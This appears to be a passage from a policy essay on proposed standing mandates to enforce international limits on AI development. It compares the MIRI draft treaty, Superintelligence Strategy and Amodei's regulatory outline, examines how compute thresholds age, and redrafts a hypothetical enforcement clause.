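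If he is right, repeal would restrain presidents less than Dixon hopes, because they would fall back on their constitutional powers, as Trump did over Iran. But they would lose a ready justification for fighting past the 60-day limit and would have to defend their broader constitutional claims more often. Congress may take a long time to act in any case. KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization* reports that in mid-2026 lawmakers were still trying to repeal a 1957 authorization for the Middle East.

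## 2023 to 2026: proposals for standing powers to enforce limits on AI

Governments have not agreed on any international limit on how capable an AI system may be, and no international body is authorized in advance to use force against a state or company that builds a dangerous one. The Security Council could act against an AI project under Chapter VII, but only through a new vote, subject to the veto. The European Union comes closest to a standing mandate, meaning permission for coercive action granted in advance and left in force for future cases. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the maker of a general-purpose model to withdraw it from the European market and can fine a company that refuses. That power does not extend to models that a company trains and uses elsewhere without offering them in Europe.

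Some writers on AI risk want much stronger powers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, written when there had been "few attempts to draft concrete proposals". Three later proposals would enforce such limits in different ways.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until it can be done safely. They concede that the political will for such a treaty "does not exist today".

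In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for dominance through AI, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines an American law that would let the government stop risky training. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies the law would govern.

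| | MIRI draft | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Credible evidence" of work aimed at ASI in breach of the treaty | A rival's bid for dominance through AI | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who determines it | The state that acts, with a review afterward | Each rival state, from its own intelligence | The government, after testing |
| Action | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes on AI hardware | Cyberattacks, and possibly strikes on data centers | Blocking a release, a training run or internal use |
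| How thresholds change | One official for thirty days, then an executive council | No formal thresholds | Left to the legislation |
| End | Each action ends with the threat, and the treaty lasts until ASI can be built safely | No fixed end | Left to the legislation |

### Permission to strike

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, including one that never joined the treaty. Its limits are much tighter than those in operative paragraph 2 of Resolution 678. Actions must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The acting state must publicly identify its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the article as a pretext for regime change or taking territory.

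Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so credible evidence of an oversized training run is enough for a state to act. The director-general of the treaty's technical body can also change those limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change sensibly lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, but until then one official's decision could change which data centers parties may attack.

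The draft could also allow a reverse veto. The executive council, which would start with only the United States and China, must decide by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body. If the United States bombed a data center, it could probably block both a finding that the attack was disproportionate and a certificate that the threat was over. Most other parties could not block such decisions about their own attacks.

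Scher and colleagues cite Iraq directly. Among their precedents for Protective Actions, they list Chapter VII, the UNSCOM inspections and Operation Desert Fox, which they describe as the eventual result of Iraq's noncompliance. They don't mention that the Council had not authorized the bombing, or that China, one of their two founding council members, condemned it as a violation of the Charter. They do caution that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work. Desert Fox meets that modest standard, but it is a poor model for an agreement that depends on Chinese consent. (The other comparisons with Resolution 678 here are inferences, not claims by the proposals' authors.)

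The treaty also could not make every strike lawful. Its parties would promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as aggression, but that promise would not bind states outside the treaty, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their other treaties. The draft therefore relies on self-defense under Article 51, which it suggests may allow "pre-emptive actions". Lord Goldsmith's view was that self-defense does not cover non-imminent dangers. On that view, bombing a half-built data center in a country outside the treaty would still need the Security Council's authorization.

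### Deterrence and domestic law

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence, so there is no mandate for a government to stretch years later. But the Charter's ban on force, which covers threats as well as attacks, still applies to strikes on data centers. Deterrence also openly leaves each state to judge when a rival has gone too far, so two governments may set different limits and discover this only after an attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat the likelihood and stability of a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime as questions that still need research.

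Amodei's outline does not involve military force, so mistakes are much easier to correct. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the outline's central provision, which would let the government block commercial releases and internal training or deployment that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models first. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

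Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a narrower power to stop or discourage companies from deploying models with "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The November wording replaces catastrophic harm with unacceptable risk and adds internal training. Covering training is reasonable because a model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone sells it. But "unacceptable" is about as open-ended as "peace and security in the area", and officials could apply it to risks that have little to do with catastrophe.

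That matters less in domestic law than it did in Resolution 678, if Congress writes the process well. A company can usually ask a court to review an agency's order, while American judges have generally refused to decide whether a president may go to war. Congress can also amend the law, although a president who wants to keep the power could veto the change, as with the AUMFs.

### Why limits on computing power age

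Drafters need a trigger that inspectors can check before an AI system exists. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They instead propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the process that adjusts a model until it performs well, because those operations can be counted. Their proposal would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

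The number of operations used to train a model does not remain a good guide to capability for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

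The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. Starting from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, and assuming that this rate continues, its limits would age as follows:

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Status under the MIRI draft's original limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | Banned |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Banned |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned, barely |
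| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | Allowed with approval |
| 9 | 5.1 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |

By the ninth year, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could in theory complete the training in about four days. The draft lets people own that many chips without monitoring. If the computation needed for training fell by a factor of six each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below the ban's threshold in about two and a half years.

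This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, and the MIRI draft would ban research that makes training more efficient to prevent that outcome. But progress also comes in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress. A ban on research is also harder to check than a limit on chips.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried about Kaplan's figures because most proposed agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models, but not necessarily the strongest. That correction is fair, but it only means the problem will arrive later.

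OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could comply with a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable this way.

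Testing the finished model avoids that gap but comes after the training a government might have wanted to stop. The capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable, with auditors checking the accounts. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. A percentage doesn't become outdated the way a fixed threshold of 10²⁴ does. But it requires a definition of research that makes AI more capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to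 relabel their work.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) deliberately defines the term broadly, on the principle that "false-positives are better than false-negatives". This is reasonable when a mistake costs a company some of its research budget, but the same definition would be far too broad as a trigger for a military strike.

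### One clause, ten years later

A drafter who knows that every number will age may decide to leave numbers out. Suppose that in 2027 a group of states agrees to ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations and adds this invented clause:

> Parties may use all necessary means to uphold this agreement and all subsequent relevant decisions, and to restore security.

In 2030 one party exceeds the limit. Other parties disable its data center with a cyberattack, and the dispute ends in a settlement that lets inspectors visit. In 2033 the treaty's council asks parties to report any AI system of "comparable capability". The request passes easily because it seems to be about paperwork.

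By 2037 a party's health ministry runs thousands of small medical models that continually learn from one another. No single training run comes near the limit, and the drafters of 2027 had never imagined such a network. The ministry doesn't report it because it doesn't regard it as one system. A rival government wants to destroy the network, and its lawyers argue:

1. The request of 2033 came after the agreement and concerns the same subject, so it is a "subsequent relevant decision" that parties may uphold by force.
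2. The network as a whole is comparable to a banned model, so failing to report it is a breach. (The clause does not name anyone to decide this, so the rival government decides.)
3. Even without a breach, security is not restored while the network keeps improving.
4. The settlement of 2030 only suspended the permission to use force, and the new breach revives it.
5. Sabotage is necessary because an inspection would take too long.

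The health ministry can reasonably reply that "relevant decisions" meant decisions about large training runs, that the settlement ended the matter, and that only the council can find a breach. But the clause doesn't resolve any of these points. If repealing the clause takes consensus, the rival can also keep it in force.

The problem is that neither the states that signed in 2027 nor the council in 2033 voted to permit this attack. The network might still be as dangerous as the lawyers fear.

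### The clause redrafted

A narrower version might read:

Under the proposed article, a council could find, after a report by the inspectors, that a party has carried out a training run above the limit in Annex A. This would take two-thirds of the council's members, and no member would have a veto. By the same vote, the council could then authorize named parties to disable the equipment used for that run, but it would have to specify the site and the permitted measures. No other decision would permit coercive measures. The authorization would end after 90 days, or sooner if the inspectors reported that the equipment was disabled, and only a new finding and a new vote could renew or replace it. The council could also change Annex A by the same vote, but not for training that had already begun. In an emergency, the chief inspector could order a party to suspend AI training at a specified site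 for up to 14 days, but the order would not authorize others to enforce it. The article would not permit armed force that the UN Charter forbids, and it would expire after five years unless two-thirds of the parties renewed it.

| Change | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A numbered limit replaces "uphold this agreement" | A late report or other minor breach becoming a ground for attack |
| Only Annex A counts, not "subsequent relevant decisions" | The reporting request of 2033 becoming a permission to use force |
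| "Restore security" is gone | A government arguing that the danger persists without any breach |
| The council finds the breach | The attacking state judging its own case |
| The council names the parties, site and measures | Other states joining in, or one operation becoming a campaign |
| Each authorization lasts 90 days | The permission of 2030 reviving in 2037 |
| No member has a veto | One state blocking a finding, or the renewal of the article |
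| The Charter still applies | A state citing the treaty in place of a Security Council decision |

Under this version, the rival could not lawfully attack the medical network on its own judgment. It could ask the chief inspector to suspend the training for two weeks and ask the council to amend Annex A. The amendment would apply only to later training, so the council would also have to decide whether a network that never stops learning begins a new run when the suspension ends. A drafter could close this gap by defining a run as any 30 days of continuous training.

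The redraft has larger drawbacks. Powerful states might refuse to join a council without a veto. Paragraph 6 would also leave armed enforcement to the Security Council, where the United States and China could veto action against themselves and their allies. A treaty body could still publish its findings, cut off chip supplies or expel a violator, but it could not realistically bomb a permanent member into compliance. The MIRI draft is more realistic about power because it gives Washington and Beijing control, but it places weaker checks on both.

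### Speed against control

The technology gives supporters of a broad mandate a strong case. Developers will design around any narrow rule, and by the time governments agree on a new one, the system it covers may already exist. A finished model is a file that can be copied to another country, so destroying the original data center may achieve nothing. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. Amodei makes a related point about slow institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree.

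Broad wording only partly answers this. It lets a government claim that a new system is covered, but it doesn't help anyone find the system or judge whether it is dangerous. A treaty can also allow governments to act quickly without allowing them to act against anything they choose. Broad wording may even delay agreement, because governments will resist a clause they expect others to interpret too loosely, as China and Russia did when Bahrain asked for an open-ended mandate in the Strait of Hormuz.

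The case for a narrow mandate rests largely on the risk of error. Data centers with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. Those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to detect. Finding a data center is only the first step, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Evidence of what someone "imminently intends" to train would be weaker still. American and British intelligence was wrong about Iraq's stockpiles even though chemical weapons leave physical traces.

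Advocates of a broad mandate can reply that missing a real ASI project would be worse than attacking a harmless data center. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single ASI outside the treaty to a mass nuclear exchange, and if they are right, some mistaken strikes would be worth accepting. But the comparison also has to include the risks of striking. A mistaken strike on another nuclear power could itself start a nuclear war, and a government that expects to be attacked has a reason to hide its work and finish faster.

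They also observe that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary to protect itself. This is true, and it weakens the case for granting broad permission in advance. A government convinced that catastrophe is days away will probably act whatever the treaty permits. Under a narrow mandate, it would have to defend its decision as an exception, and other governments could judge it on the evidence. A broad mandate would give legal cover even to a government that was mistaken or lying.

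The better compromise is to let officials act quickly when a measure is reversible and to require a vote when it is not. A two-week suspension costs money, but it can be lifted, and inspectors can use the time to examine the system. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can already order a pause in declared training if monitoring reveals worrying behavior. The draft's dispute procedure is also meant to be fast, giving an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Frontier training runs usually take weeks or months, so a five-day wait is often acceptable, but it would be too slow after someone had copied a finished model.

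To give regulators more time, Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. Amodei would also place outside evaluators in the companies, with access similar to an employee's. They could notice a breach long before an inspector arrived from abroad, so a government would have less reason to ask for sweeping emergency powers.

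Under the MIRI draft, a training run above 10²² operations cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it in writing. A deadlock would therefore stop the developer, without anyone needing authorization to use force. But either government could hold up a harmless medical model to win a concession on something else, much as permanent members have done when UN mandates came up for renewal.
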